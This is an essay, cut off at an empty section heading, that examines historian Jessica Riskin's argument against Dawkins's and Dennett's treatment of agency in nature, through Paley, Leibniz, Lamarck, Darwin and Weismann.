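# Jessica Riskin's disagreement with Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett over agency in nature

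## What Riskin, Dawkins and Dennett each say about agency

Jessica Riskin, a historian of science at Stanford University, argues that modern biologists are wrong to treat living things as passive machines, and that they took this view from theologians without noticing. Her book *The Restless Clock* (2016) follows four centuries of argument about whether animals and people are machines and, if so, what kind. *The Power of Life* (2026) is her biography of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who published a theory of evolution fifty years before Charles Darwin. Riskin accepts natural selection, as Kirkus Reviews noted in its review of the biography, but she objects that biologists give organisms no active role.

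Two of Riskin's main opponents are Richard Dawkins, the British evolutionary biologist who wrote *The Selfish Gene* (1976), and Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher of mind who died in 2024. The Stanford News article *Stanford historian examines age-old inquiry about what it means to be 'living'* (2016) lists both among the thinkers she criticises, and in 2026 she criticised Dawkins in an essay, *Dawkins' neo-Darwinism is itself a religious theory*. Neo-Darwinism is the evolutionary theory that explains adaptation by natural selection and denies that offspring inherit changes their parents underwent during life. Neither man appears to have answered Riskin in print, so any reply on their behalf has to be reconstructed from things they wrote for other purposes, mostly before her first book on the subject came out.

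### Riskin's definition and the rule she attacks

Riskin defines agency in her introduction as "an intrinsic capacity to act in the world" (quoted in Scialabba, 2016, *The Difference It Makes*). On her account, consciousness requires agency, but a thing can have agency without being conscious. Whether it has agency depends on where its activity starts. A billiard ball that rolls because another ball hit it looks passive, but an asparagus fern that sends a shoot across a room overnight does not. She suggests that one might even see agency in a compass needle swinging north, or in electrons moving so as to conserve charge.

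The compass needle is an odd example, since physicists explain its swing by the Earth's magnetic field, which is outside the needle. Riskin is careful to speak of activity that "appears" to originate within a thing, but her concept of agency is still very wide. Dennett's covers far fewer of the simplest things.

Riskin describes two traditions, both of which hold that living things are machines. Passive mechanism, which she also calls "brute mechanism", holds that a living thing's order and motion come from outside it. In the seventeenth century the outside source was a designing God; for neo-Darwinists, she told Carroll, it is natural selection. Active mechanism holds that living things are wholly natural machines that move, make and transform themselves. She counts the philosopher Leibniz and Lamarck among those who held this view. Riskin said the active mechanists were the ones trying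 to do without a supernatural God when Carroll admitted that he had heard "active" as mystical and "mechanism" as hard-headed, or roughly so.

Riskin attacks the rule that "a scientific explanation must not attribute will or agency to natural phenomena". She illustrates it with a joke that Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's friend and defender, made to an Edinburgh audience in 1868. Huxley argued that scientists ought to be able to explain life from the components of protoplasm, the living stuff of cells, with no extra force called vitality. He said that water has remarkable properties too, and nobody supposes that something called "aquosity" took possession of the hydrogen and oxygen and guided them to their places. Riskin observes that the joke depends on the rule. The same rule forbids an engineer to say that the weight in a clock wants to be nearer the centre of the earth, or that steam intends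 to rise. Hardly anyone minds the rule for clocks and engines, but Riskin thinks scientists have been much less sure of themselves with living things. She told Stanford News that she questions their conviction "not as a biologist, but as a historian".

### Dawkins on genes and their vehicles

Dawkins argues that natural selection preserves genes, because a single gene, in the form of copies, may last for millions of years. An individual organism dies, and sexual reproduction breaks up its particular set of genes in every generation. Dawkins therefore treats genes as the replicators of evolution, the things whose copies multiply or die out, and organisms as the vehicles, or "survival machines", that carry them. Biologists call this the gene's-eye view. In an interview for Edge, *This Is My Vision of "Life"*, Dawkins said that natural selection is about "the differential survival of coded information".

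Brewer (2025), in *On Dawkins*, stresses that none of this was a new finding. George C. Williams and W. D. Hamilton had worked out gene-centred theory in the 1960s, and Dawkins supplied a way of seeing facts that biologists already had. It is most useful for cases like the sterile worker ant, whose behaviour can't be explained as a way of leaving offspring of its own. Hamilton had shown that a gene for helping relatives spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative carries a copy of the same gene by descent. For full siblings *r* is one half, so a gene that makes a bird forgo one chick will still spread if it adds more than two to a brother's or sister's brood.

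Dawkins's account does not require genes to want or choose anything. Genes have effects, and some of those effects lead to more copies of the genes. In a note to a later edition of *The Selfish Gene*, he discusses the habit of talking about animals, plants and genes as if they were consciously planning their own success. He calls it "a language of convenience" and thinks it harmless unless it reaches people ill-equipped to understand it. Alan Jacobs quotes the note in *Automata, Animal-Machines, and Us*, a review of *The Restless Clock*, and reads Dawkins as moving agency from the organism down to the gene. This is half right, because Dawkins moves the explanation to the gene but does not make the gene an agent.

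Riskin's word "passive" fits a vehicle reasonably well, but "vehicle" describes the organism's role in explanations of adaptation, so Dawkins could consistently say that a heron hunts. He also makes an exception for people, writing in 1976 that they can rebel against their selfish replicators.

### Dennett on stances, reasons and patterns

Dennett approaches agency from the viewpoint of an observer who wants to predict what a thing will do next. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he considered "True Believers", a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the flagship expression of his position. The chapter sets out three strategies of prediction, which can be illustrated with a heron feeding in a shallow pool.

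An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what the heron will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The observer can easily predict that the bird will sink a little if the mud gives way. In principle, the observer could also predict everything else the bird does, including the strike of its bill, but only by tracking every molecule in it.

The design stance takes less work. The observer ignores most of the physics and assumes that each part will do what it is for. A heron's neck has a kink that lets it fold up and then shoot out straight, so the observer can predict a fast stab without knowing any muscle chemistry. The prediction fails if the neck is injured, because it depends on the neck working as it should.

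Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the heron as a rational agent. They work out what the bird ought to believe, given where it is standing and what it can see, and what it ought to want. They then predict that it will do whatever its beliefs suggest will get it what it wants. The heron wants fish and sees one just out of reach, so it will take a slow step, freeze and strike. If the fish slips behind a reed, the heron will lean round the reed. Someone can predict this without knowing how the heron's neck or nerves work, and the same prediction works just as well for an egret with a different brain.

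Dennett then uses this test to define an intentional system as anything whose behaviour an observer can predict reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance. In his view, there is no further fact about whether it "really" has beliefs and desires. The definition excludes a lectern. An observer could say that the lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it is already there, but Dennett argues that this gains the observer nothing, because anyone could already predict that it will stay put. Riskin's compass needle also fails the test, because a line of physics is enough to predict its behaviour completely.

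Dennett treats reasons the same way. There is a good reason for a heron to freeze, since fish flee from movement, but the heron need not know it. Herons that froze caught more fish and left more young, so the reason explains why the habit spread, even though no mind ever held it. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. His favourite example, which Public Discourse recounts in a review of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), is the Australian termite castle, which looks much like Gaudí's church in Barcelona. Gaudí had reasons in mind for the shape of his building. There are also reasons for the castle's shape, but no termite has them in mind. Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". The philosopher Thomas Nagel, reviewing the same book in The New York Review of Books, agrees that the phrase also covers most of what human beings do, from digesting a meal to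 turning sound into sentences.

Dennett insists that every such competence have the right sort of history. He uses "crane" for a process that produces complicated things out of simpler ones and is itself made of known materials. A "skyhook" is an imaginary lifting device that hangs from nothing, and he uses the word for a mind, force or power that comes first and explains design without needing an explanation. Natural selection is a crane, and so is a human engineer, because natural selection and culture produced the engineer.

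In a 1991 paper, "Real Patterns", Dennett responded to the objection that, on his account, beliefs and desires like the heron's are only a convenient fiction in the observer's head. He argued that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. He illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off at the next step. These rules cover only single cells and their neighbours, yet a group of five cells called the glider re-forms one square further along a diagonal every four steps.

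Suppose a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells holds only one glider. Listing every cell takes a million bits. Once an observer has defined what a glider is, describing this one takes about 24 bits, with 20 for its position, 2 for which of four directions it is travelling in and 2 for its stage in a four-step cycle. The observer can also predict where it will be a thousand steps later without computing any cells. Dennett holds that beliefs and desires are real in this way, as patterns that are there to find, though a heron is a much noisier case than a glider. He extends the idea to the everyday world of colours, faces and voices, whose contents, in a line that Nagel quotes, are "not mere fictions but different versions of what actually exists: real patterns".

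### Agency made of parts that have none

Dennett holds that agency is real and that it arises from mindless machinery. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), in a sentence quoted by Public Discourse, he writes that a "mindless little scrap of molecular machinery" is "the ultimate basis of all agency". In the same book, he places the birth of agency in the first large molecules complex enough to do things. In a 2017 exchange about free will, he describes the self as a "seat of agency" whose rational choices are the work of smaller agencies spread through the brain. Riskin's side of the argument can obscure this. Stanford News summarises the tradition she opposes as one that reduces the mind to "passive mechanical parts", but as a description of Dennett, this leaves out his account of agency.

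Dennett explains a clever agent as a team of less clever ones, each with a narrower job. He explains each of those in the same way, until the jobs are so simple that a switch could do them. No agents are left at that level, and Dennett thinks nothing has been lost, just as the glider still exists when someone looks at its individual cells.

Riskin calls agency a "primitive, prerequisite quality", and the dissenters she champions held that it is "an essential and ineradicable part of nature". If agency is primitive, it is present at every level, and an account that builds it from parts without agency is explaining something else. Here her position does conflict with Dennett's. He might have replied, though he never made this argument to her, that a primitive capacity to act is a skyhook. Riskin would reject that, because she thinks mechanists who treat nature as passive are the ones who need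 something outside it to set the machinery going. Each side can therefore accuse the other of covertly assuming a mind. The disagreement may still be smaller than the word "primitive" suggests. Riskin wants agency naturalised, and agency could be ineradicable, in the sense that no adequate biology could leave it out, and still have an explanation.

In 2020 Dennett moved some way towards Riskin's view. He and Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who studies how cells build bodies, published *How to understand cells, tissues and organisms as agents with agendas* in the magazine *Aeon*, under the heading "Cognition all the way down" (Levin and Dennett, 2020). They say that biologists' caution about purposes, which Riskin also objects to, "has gone too far". They compare this caution to behaviourism, the school of psychology that refused to speak of beliefs and hopes, and recommend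 "anthropomorphising all sorts of living things".

Their case is partly practical. Someone who treats cells as "dumb bricks to be micromanaged" will not learn how to grow an organ for transplant, because the cells already have ways of deciding where to go and what to stick to (quotation reproduced in El Dispensador's *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas*, 2020). On this scheme, a cell differs from an animal in the size of its goals. Mind Matters (2020) explains that a single cell's goals are about as big as the cell and consist of keeping its own condition steady, while tissues, brains and ant colonies can represent and pursue bigger ones.

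The essay also sets limits on cells' agency that Riskin does not. It describes cells as agents, "even if unthinking ones", with no insight into their own talents, and models their purposes on the engineering of self-regulating machines, "without mysticism". A hostile critic, in Future and Cosmos' *Why Imagining "Cognition All the Way Down" Does Nothing to Explain Morphogenesis* (2022), complains that it is hard to tell whether Levin and Dennett think cells are really agents. "Real Patterns" contains an answer, which is that a cell is an agent to the extent that treating it as one yields predictions that would otherwise take vastly more chemistry. Levin has since tried to quantify that extent. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis Ciure and Levin (2025) propose to look for cognition by measuring how efficiently a living system searches for solutions to its problems.

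The essay therefore resolves most of Dennett's disagreement with Riskin over the rule against agency, at least for living things. Dennett came to think, as Riskin does, that the rule makes biologists miss discoveries. The essay changes little about their disagreement over what agency is. Levin and Dennett justify describing things as agents by how useful the description is, and they expect it to be useful for cells but would not expect it to be useful for a compass needle.

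### The dispute over as-if language

Biologists say that proteins regulate, that cells harvest energy and that genes dictate. Officially this is as-if language, in which talk of aims is only shorthand. Riskin thinks biologists accept this account too easily. When she raised the matter with a biologist friend, the friend agreed that colleagues constantly attribute intentions to cells and molecules but, Jacobs reports, called this "a kind of placeholder" for explanations they can't yet give. The more biologists learn, the friend said, the less purposeful the phenomena will seem. When Riskin pressed, the friend laughed nervously and conceded that "it's a matter of faith", as Scialabba quotes, and that, as with any matter of faith, the possibility of error was not up for consideration.

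Riskin argues that scientists uphold the ban on attributing agency to nature in principle but break it in practice, and that nobody has shown they could avoid breaking it. If purposeful language will disappear only when biology is complete, then the claim that biologists can do without it is a forecast. Huxley made the same forecast in 1868, and he too said he lived in hope and faith that it would come true.

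This argument weakens the friend's position much more than Dawkins's, because Dawkins defends the shorthand on different grounds. The friend promised an explanation that does not exist yet. Dawkins wrote in *The Selfish Gene* that a biologist can translate the loose talk back into respectable terms at any time, which means that the explanation already exists. For example, suppose that two versions of a heron gene differ only in that one lengthens the legs slightly, and that birds carrying it leave on average 1 per cent more copies of it per generation. In the simplest model, the ratio of the long-legged version to the other grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, or about 21,000-fold over a thousand generations. "The gene wants longer legs" is shorthand for this growth and does not attribute a desire to the gene. This answer to Riskin is again a reconstruction, but Dawkins's text supports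 it directly.

Some biologists would rather not use the shorthand at all. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne, on the blog Why Evolution Is True, in *More misguided critique of the modern theory of evolution* (2026), attacked a review of *The Power of Life* for its talk of organisms' intentions and interests. Natural selection has nothing to do with the self-interest of organisms, Coyne wrote, and most of them have none. (Coyne had not read Riskin's book, and aimed the criticism at the reviewer.)

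The translation in terms of selection works best for sentences about why a trait spread, and less well for sentences about what an animal is doing now. We say "The heron is trying to reach the fish" to predict what the bird will do if the fish moves, and replacing that sentence with a history of leg genes loses the prediction. Jacobs, following Riskin, asks why biologists find the language of purpose so convenient. Dawkins's note doesn't answer this question. Dennett's answer is that the language is convenient because it describes real patterns, which natural selection produced. This answer treats talk of a heron's aims as more than a manner of speaking, which is a good part of what Riskin wanted, but it doesn't make agency a basic ingredient of the world.

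## The historical evidence: Paley's watch, Leibniz's clock and Lamarck's theory

Riskin's main argument against the rule that scientists shouldn't attribute agency to nature is historical. She says the people who first denied that nature had agency believed in a God who could supply it instead. Their successors dropped God but still denied that nature had agency.

### From Descartes to Paley's watch

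Riskin's account starts with Aristotle's doctrine of souls. Plants had a vegetative soul, which made them grow. Animals also had a sensitive soul, and people had a rational soul as well as the other two. In the seventeenth century the French philosopher René Descartes kept only the rational soul. He held that everything else in a living body was matter, which moved only when other matter pushed it. Riskin told Carroll that Descartes thought animals could be explained as clockwork could, by their material parts, but not that they really were clockwork.

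In *Dilemmas of a Modern Machine-Man*, a draft introduction to *The Restless Clock*, Riskin writes that a passive world of artefacts "cannot stand on its own as a plausible account of living nature". If nothing in an eye has any purpose, we still have to explain why its parts fit together so well. John Ray and Robert Boyle, who were theologians as well as students of nature, explained the fit by God's workmanship and then used it as evidence that God exists, which is the argument from design. The argument made passive matter useful to religion, because matter that could do less by itself had more need of a maker. The English doctor William Coward, whom Alan Jacobs quotes in *Automata, Animal-Machines, and Us*, called man "a curious Frame of Clock-Work" in 1702 and took this to show that only an Almighty Power could have made him.

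The best-known version of the argument from design is in *Natural Theology* (1802), by the English clergyman William Paley. Paley says that someone who kicks a stone on a heath may suppose it has always been there, but someone who finds a watch must conclude it had a maker. Riskin points out that the watch just lies there. "What if it yelped and scuttled away?" she asked Carroll. Anyone who saw that might think the watch had got there by itself.

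Paley considered something close to this. In his second chapter he imagines discovering that the watch contains machinery for making other watches, and says that the finder should then admire its maker even more. His argument therefore allows for a fairly active watch. It is weakened only if the watch descends from simpler watches and nobody planned the improvements, which is roughly what Lamarck and Darwin each proposed about animals.

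Darwin knew Paley almost by heart from his student days at Cambridge. Riskin thinks that Darwin put natural selection where Paley had put God, though she adds that he never described it that way. Later Darwinists, led by the German biologist August Weismann, rejected the parts of Darwin's theory in which organisms change their descendants through their own behaviour. That left a passive organism, acted on by outside causes. Riskin also thinks that biologists slid from saying that an animal's efforts make no difference to evolution to calling animals, by the middle of the twentieth century, mere vehicles of their genes. This is why she told Carroll in 2026 that Dawkins is, ironically, "the heir to William Paley".

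Dawkins would accept that he inherited something from Paley. He took the title of *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) from Paley's watch, and the book praises Paley for seeing that living complexity needs a special kind of explanation. In a book review for American Scientist (2010), the philosopher of science John Dupré found it curious that Dawkins, Dennett and the creationists all agree that life looks just as if someone had designed it, and he thinks they are all wrong. But a biologist can evidently give up Paley's language without attributing agency to nature. John Reiss, whose *Not by Design* was the book under review, wants to remove purpose from biology more thoroughly than Darwin did, which is nearly the opposite of what Riskin proposes. His hero is the naturalist Georges Cuvier, Lamarck's great enemy, who wrote a vicious eulogy of him.

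### Leibniz's restless clock

Riskin took her title from a remark by Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician. Leibniz pointed out that the German word for a clock's balance, the part that swings to and fro to keep time, is *Unruhe*, which also means disquiet. He said that human bodies are like this too, since they "can never be perfectly at their ease". Leibniz was using the clock, then the standard example of passive matter, as an example of agitation.

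This had a basis in physics. Descartes held that the total of size times speed stays the same when bodies interact. In 1686 Leibniz objected with an example. Lifting a one-pound weight four feet takes as much effort as lifting a four-pound weight one foot, so the two should gain equal force if they fall back down. Galileo had shown that the speed of a falling body grows with the square root of the distance, so the light weight lands at twice the speed of the heavy one. Size times speed is then 1 × 2 = 2 for the light weight but 4 × 1 = 4 for the heavy one. Size times the *square* of speed is 4 for both (1 × 2² and 4 × 1²). Leibniz called this quantity *vis viva*, or living force, and it is twice what physicists now call kinetic energy.

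Leibniz concluded that bodies contain an active force beyond their size, shape and motion. He thought the world ultimately consists of monads, simple units that are more like minds than atoms. Scialabba quotes Leibniz's summary that everything in nature happens mechanically "but that the principles of mechanism are metaphysical". Scialabba then adds, "I am inclined to pardon Voltaire", who had made fun of Leibniz in *Candide*.

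Leibniz does not fit well in a tradition of people trying to do without a supernatural God, since he believed that God had created the monads and arranged in advance for them to keep in step with one another. In the *Monadology* he calls a living body a kind of divine machine. When he quarrelled with Newton's followers in 1715, he complained that their God was a poor watchmaker who had to wind up his watch from time to time. Julien Offray de La Mettrie and Denis Diderot, French materialists of the mid-eighteenth century, are better examples for Riskin, because they did try to imagine living machinery that had put itself together over many generations. Riskin finds purposeful machinery in their work, but Reiss, in Dupré's summary, counts the French philosophers of that period among those who wanted no purpose in nature at all.

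### Lamarck's power of life

Riskin most admires Lamarck, who was professor of insects and worms at the natural history museum in Paris during the French Revolution and Napoleon's reign. He coined the word "invertebrate" and was one of several people who coined "biology" at about the same time. In an interview reprinted as La Vie Zine's *A Purposeful Account of Life* (2026), Riskin says that Lamarck's core idea was that only living things can compose and create. They build their own bodies out of the elements, as well as much of the world around them, which forces of destruction are always wearing down. She gave Carroll the example of the White Cliffs of Dover, which consist of the remains of organisms.

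In *Philosophie zoologique* (1809), Lamarck attributed evolution to two causes. The first is *le pouvoir de la vie*, the power of life. He thought that heat or electricity acting on lifeless matter produced the simplest organisms, and that the power of life then made living matter more and more complex. Riskin insists that Lamarck meant a material force. The physics of the time included many tendencies, such as that of magnets to attract or of heavy things to fall, and he was adding one more.

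Lamarck's second cause is the way organisms respond to their circumstances. More complex organisms respond in more sophisticated ways, but only birds and mammals respond by acts of will. Lamarck thought that the environment reshapes an animal only indirectly. New surroundings change what the animal needs, so it behaves differently, and if the change lasts, the new behaviour becomes a habit. The habit strengthens the organs the animal uses and weakens the ones it neglects. Its young inherit the difference, provided both parents have acquired it.

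Each change is minute, but the changes add up over thousands of generations. Lamarck thought that shorebirds wade for food but dislike getting wet, so they keep stretching their legs and end up on stilts. Ducks and swans like the water, so their legs stay short. Their necks grow long instead, from reaching down for food. The giraffe that everyone associates with Lamarck takes up a single paragraph of his works, as George Levine, a scholar of Darwin, notes in Skeptic's *Was Lamarck Right About Evolution?*

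Riskin is right that all this is naturalistic, in the sense that no God intervenes. According to Jacobs, Dawkins has called Lamarck a "miracle-monger", which seems unfair. But a cause can be natural and still explain very little. Newton gave a law for gravity that astronomers could use to work out the moon's orbit, whereas Lamarck gave no law for the power of life. Saying that organisms became complex because of a tendency to become complex therefore explains little more than "aquosity" did in Huxley's joke. Scialabba makes a similar complaint about Riskin's own concept of agency, which he compares to explaining that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Lamarck's second cause is a better explanation because it makes a definite claim about what offspring inherit, which biologists could test.

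### What Darwin kept

Riskin is right to correct the common textbook account in which Darwin refuted Lamarck. Darwin believed in the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which he called the effects of use and disuse, and kept the idea in every edition of *On the Origin of Species*. Levine points out that "use and disuse" appears in the book's last paragraph, in the list of laws that produced the tangled bank. In 1868 Darwin proposed a mechanism for this inheritance, called pangenesis. He supposed that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, or gemmules, which parents pass on to their offspring, so that a change in a blacksmith's arm could reach the blacksmith's children. Jacobs is mistaken in writing that Darwin would later reject the idea that creatures transmit acquired traits.

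Riskin goes further and describes Darwin as torn between Paley's passive organism and Lamarck's active one. She thinks he adopted Lamarck's forces of change for good naturalist reasons, to avoid assigning purpose to a God outside nature. He may also have had a more ordinary motive, since he needed a source of variation and knew nothing of genes. But in an 1844 letter to the botanist Joseph Hooker he wrote "Heaven forfend me from Lamarck nonsense", meaning the tendency to progress and the idea that animals adapt by slowly willing it. So Darwin accepted Lamarck's view of inheritance but rejected his power of life, and Darwin's gemmules don't strive for anything.

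Sexual selection is a stronger case for Riskin. Darwin held that animals shape one another over generations by choosing mates according to their own standards of beauty, which makes their choices a cause of evolution. But neo-Darwinists kept this idea, and Dawkins discusses it at length, so it doesn't separate Darwin from them the way use and disuse does.

### The quarrel over adaptation

Riskin finds the passive model again in a dispute among evolutionists in the late twentieth century. In 1979 two Harvard biologists, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, attacked adaptationism, the practice of explaining most traits of organisms as solutions favoured by natural selection. They took their example from St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Resting a dome on arches leaves tapering triangular spaces between the arches as a by-product, but the mosaics in St Mark's fill these spaces so beautifully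 that a visitor might think the architect had put them there for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin argued that many traits are by-products too, and that biologists were inventing uses for them. Dawkins and Dennett became the best-known defenders of adaptationism.

Riskin compares strict adaptationists to the old natural theologians. This is a fair comparison of their methods, and Dennett more or less agreed with it. He described adaptationism as reverse engineering, in which a biologist asks what each part is for, as an engineer might with a captured machine. But Riskin also writes that adaptationists took nature's arrangements to be optimal and "therefore normatively correct and good". Scialabba calls this inference fallacious, finds it unclear whose opinion the sentence is meant to convey, and thinks an accusation of social Darwinism is out of place.

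He is right. An engineer can work out what a landmine is for, and even admire how well it works, without thinking it good that anyone laid it. Dawkins warned readers of *The Selfish Gene* not to take their morals from evolution. He also did not think everything in nature is optimal. *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) has a chapter on why selection falls short of perfection, and *The Blind Watchmaker* points out that the human retina is wired back to front, so light passes through the wiring before it reaches the cells that detect it.

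The dispute is awkward for Riskin in any case. Gould and Lewontin called their opponents "Panglossian", after Dr Pangloss in *Candide*, Voltaire's caricature of Leibniz. Riskin protests that the caricature is unjust, but the label still links her opponents to the philosopher she counts as an ally. As Scialabba says, both sides also disavowed any appeal to the agency of individual organisms.

### Whether a theological origin counts against an idea

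Even if Riskin's history is right in outline and the idea of the passive organism came out of natural theology, the idea could still be good. An idea's origin matters mainly when people have no other grounds for believing it. Riskin supplied an example herself when she told Carroll that Copernicus was a church canon working on a church problem, the correct date of Easter. Nobody doubts that the earth goes round the sun for that reason.

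Riskin puts a lot of weight on the origins of ideas, as in her 2025 essay in *The New York Review of Books*, "Turtles All the Way Up". The essay reviews *Determined* (2023), in which the Stanford neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues that biology and environment fix everything a person does, so nobody has free will. Riskin traces this view to the French astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace, who stated in 1814 that each state of the universe determines the next, and from Laplace back to Protestant theologians. She includes a quiz, which Kieran Setiya describes in his Substack post "Reader's Digest" (2025), where readers guess whether Sapolsky or John Calvin wrote each of four sentences. She concludes that determinism "remains what it has been from the beginning: a theology".

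Jerry Coyne, a determinist himself, attacked the essay in Why Evolution Is True's *Another wonky critique of determinism in a review of Sapolsky's book "Determined"* (2025). He said that calling the denial of free will a theology is like calling atheism one. He also argued that evidence can bear on determinism without proving it. If people could move objects by thinking about them, for instance, that would count in favour of free will. These are good points, but Coyne also suspected Riskin of wanting something supernatural, when she wants to keep agency inside nature.

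Riskin's stronger objection to Sapolsky does not depend on history. He reviews several bodies of research, admits that none of them disproves free will, and then says that together they leave no room for it. Riskin asked whether many failures to prove something can add up to a proof. Eclectic Inquiries' *Determinism is not Fatalism*, a blog post defending Sapolsky, replies that scientists usually count it as a strength when separate fields point the same way. Such agreement does strengthen the case if each field makes determinism somewhat more likely. But finding that hormones or upbringing influence behaviour does not show that they determine it, however many such influences are found.

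Sapolsky replied in the letters pages that April, in an exchange titled *Half-Cups Runneth Over* (Sapolsky and Riskin, 2025). He restated his thesis and his "passing opinion" that the world would become more humane if people gave up the myth of free will. Riskin had drawn a much darker moral, saying that his model sorts people by class, biology and cultural stereotype, so that the garbage collector can't help but be a garbage collector (quoted in Mind Matters' *Arguments Against Free Will Viewed as Junk Science?*, 2025). Sapolsky could agree with the last part and say that this is why nobody should look down on the garbage collector.

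Setiya admires Riskin's writing but thinks her essay never addresses the main philosophical question of whether people could be free even if determinism were true. Eclectic Inquiries makes the corresponding point about agency. Electric toothbrushes are deterministic and passive, but that doesn't mean everything deterministic is passive. For example, someone who has promised to help a friend clear a yard may think it over and decide to keep the promise. Even if earlier causes fixed every step, the thinking made a difference, because with different thoughts they would have stayed at home.

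Dennett had argued this way for decades. He was a compatibilist, meaning he thought free will and determinism could both be real. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003) he says that people confuse "determined" with "inevitable". Something is inevitable if nobody can avoid it, and what a creature can avoid depends on its abilities. The rules of the Game of Life fix every future state of the board, yet Dennett thought that a large enough pattern could detect an approaching glider and protect itself. In *The Atlantic denies the existence of free will but says that determinism makes us behave badly*, published on Why Evolution Is True, Coyne complains that compatibilists like Dennett simply redefined free will so that they could tell people they had it. The complaint does not apply to agency as Riskin defines it, because something can have the capacity to act in the world without being able to escape the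 laws of physics. If Dennett is right, most of the agency she wants can exist in a deterministic world, and the link between determinism and passive matter is an accident of history.

Riskin also charges that there was "a sort of eugenic logic" in the idea that living things are passive. She told Carroll that the founders of the modern synthesis, the mid-twentieth-century union of neo-Darwinism with genetics, were eugenicists "pretty much without exception". One of them, Julian Huxley, hoped that people would become the "general managers of evolution", and at a London conference in 1962 Francis Crick suggested, partly in jest, that a government could put a sterilising agent in the food and license people to have children. Levine finds the connection too close to be an accident. Riskin is mostly right about the people, although J. B. S. Haldane, whom she names, argued against the compulsory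 sterilisation schemes of his day in *Heredity and Politics* (1938). But to show that the passive model was responsible, she would need to show that believers in an active organism behaved better, and eugenics seems to have had supporters on both sides. The American palaeontologist Edward Drinker Cope, a neo-Lamarckian who thought that animals' own efforts drove evolution, ranked the human races and in 1890 urged the United States to send its black citizens to Africa. Paul Kammerer, the Viennese biologist who claimed to have shown the inheritance of acquired characteristics in toads, was a socialist and much more humane, but he too promoted a kind of eugenics, in which better living conditions would improve the hereditary stock.

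### Dawkins's answer to Paley

*The Blind Watchmaker* contains an answer to the claim that Dawkins is Paley's heir. Dawkins argues there that a designer cannot explain complexity, because anyone able to plan an eye must be at least as complex as an eye. The explanation therefore assumes the complexity it is meant to explain. Natural selection can start with things simpler than an eye. They need only copy themselves, with occasional errors that affect how many copies come next.

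Dawkins illustrates the power of small steps with a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including the spaces. A machine typing at random from 27 keys has about one chance in 10<sup>40</sup> of producing the line per attempt. He wrote a program that started with a random string, made copies with a few errors, kept the copy closest to the line and repeated the process. It reached the line in 43 generations. He warns that the program is misleading in one respect, because he set the target in advance and evolution has no target.

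That warning bears on Riskin's claim that selection took over God's position. Paley's watchmaker stands outside the watch and knows what it is for. Selection consists of some herons leaving more young than others, partly because of how well they hunt, so it involves no knowledge and is not really outside the organism. Neo-Darwinists do hold that a heron has no control over which mutations it passes on, and Riskin's word "passive" is accurate about that.

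In his last chapter Dawkins applies the argument to Lamarck, who took it for granted that living bodies improve with use. If someone goes barefoot, the skin on their soles thickens, whereas a shoe wears thin. Dawkins says that this tendency to improve is itself an adaptation that needs explaining, and that selection explains it, because animals whose skin thickened under wear did better than animals whose skin didn't. The same reasoning applies to a heron's ability to form useful habits. On this view organisms really are active, but their activity is a product of selection and can't replace selection as an explanation.

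Riskin could accept this. She explains in La Vie Zine that by "Lamarck was right", the words that end her biography, she means that living beings act purposefully and that their actions "make a difference to the course of evolution". Selection could have produced the heron's ability to learn, and herons that learn to hunt in deeper water could still change which legs selection favours next.

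## The biological evidence: do organisms shape their own evolution?

Few biologists would dispute "Lamarck was right" if it means only that animals' behaviour affects the course of evolution. Riskin told Carroll that she knew the line was polemical and that she wasn't saying Darwin was wrong. She goes further in *What Lamarck's Giraffe Got Right* (2026), an essay in *Nautilus*, where she offers research on epigenetic inheritance as evidence that offspring can inherit changes their parents acquired. In Deborah Kalb Books' *Q&A with Jessica Riskin* (2026), she also calls for a science that acknowledges the "irreducible agency" of living beings.

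Three claims need separate evidence: that organisms' behaviour affects natural selection, that organisms pass on traits they acquire, and that they have agency. A lizard's habits can change which traits natural selection favours even if its young inherit nothing it acquired. If they do inherit something it acquired, biologists may still be able to explain the inheritance through molecules that have no agency. Most of Riskin's examples support only the claim about behaviour.

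### Weismann's mice

In October 1887 August Weismann cut the tails off twelve white mice and began to breed from them. He did the same to their descendants. In his 1888 lecture "The Supposed Transmission of Mutilations", he reported that five generations of tailless parents had produced 901 young, all with normal tails.

Textbooks still present Weismann's tail-cutting experiment as a refutation of Lamarck. Riskin told Carroll that it was "really sort of a gimmick", because Lamarck thought animals transformed themselves through their own habits, and losing a tail is not a habit. Weismann knew this, and was answering popular stories such as one about a cat that loses its tail in an accident and then has tailless kittens. Lamarck had complained about a similar experiment, in which the physiologist César Legallois decapitated baby rabbits, forced air into their lungs and watched their limbs move.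 According to an extract from Riskin's biography of Lamarck in Stanford University's *Diving into the mind of pioneering French biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck*, he objected that one can learn nothing about voluntary movements from involuntary ones in a disabled animal.

Riskin also says that Darwin never thought animals passed on amputations, but this is not quite right. Darwin collected reports of inherited injuries and took seriously the physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard's claim that guinea pigs that had gnawed off their toes after a nerve operation had young with missing toes. So the evidence from the mice did count against something Darwin partly believed.

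They show nothing about habits, but Darwin supplied a better argument against Lamarck in the *Origin*. In some ant species the soldiers have enormous jaws and are sterile. Because they have no offspring, they can't pass on any effects of using their jaws. The jaws must have evolved because colonies with better-armed soldiers produced more queens and males. Weismann relied heavily on this argument in an 1893 dispute with the philosopher Herbert Spencer. It shows that selection can build elaborate structures without the inherited effects of habit, though it doesn't prove that animals never inherit such effects.

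### Finches and lizards

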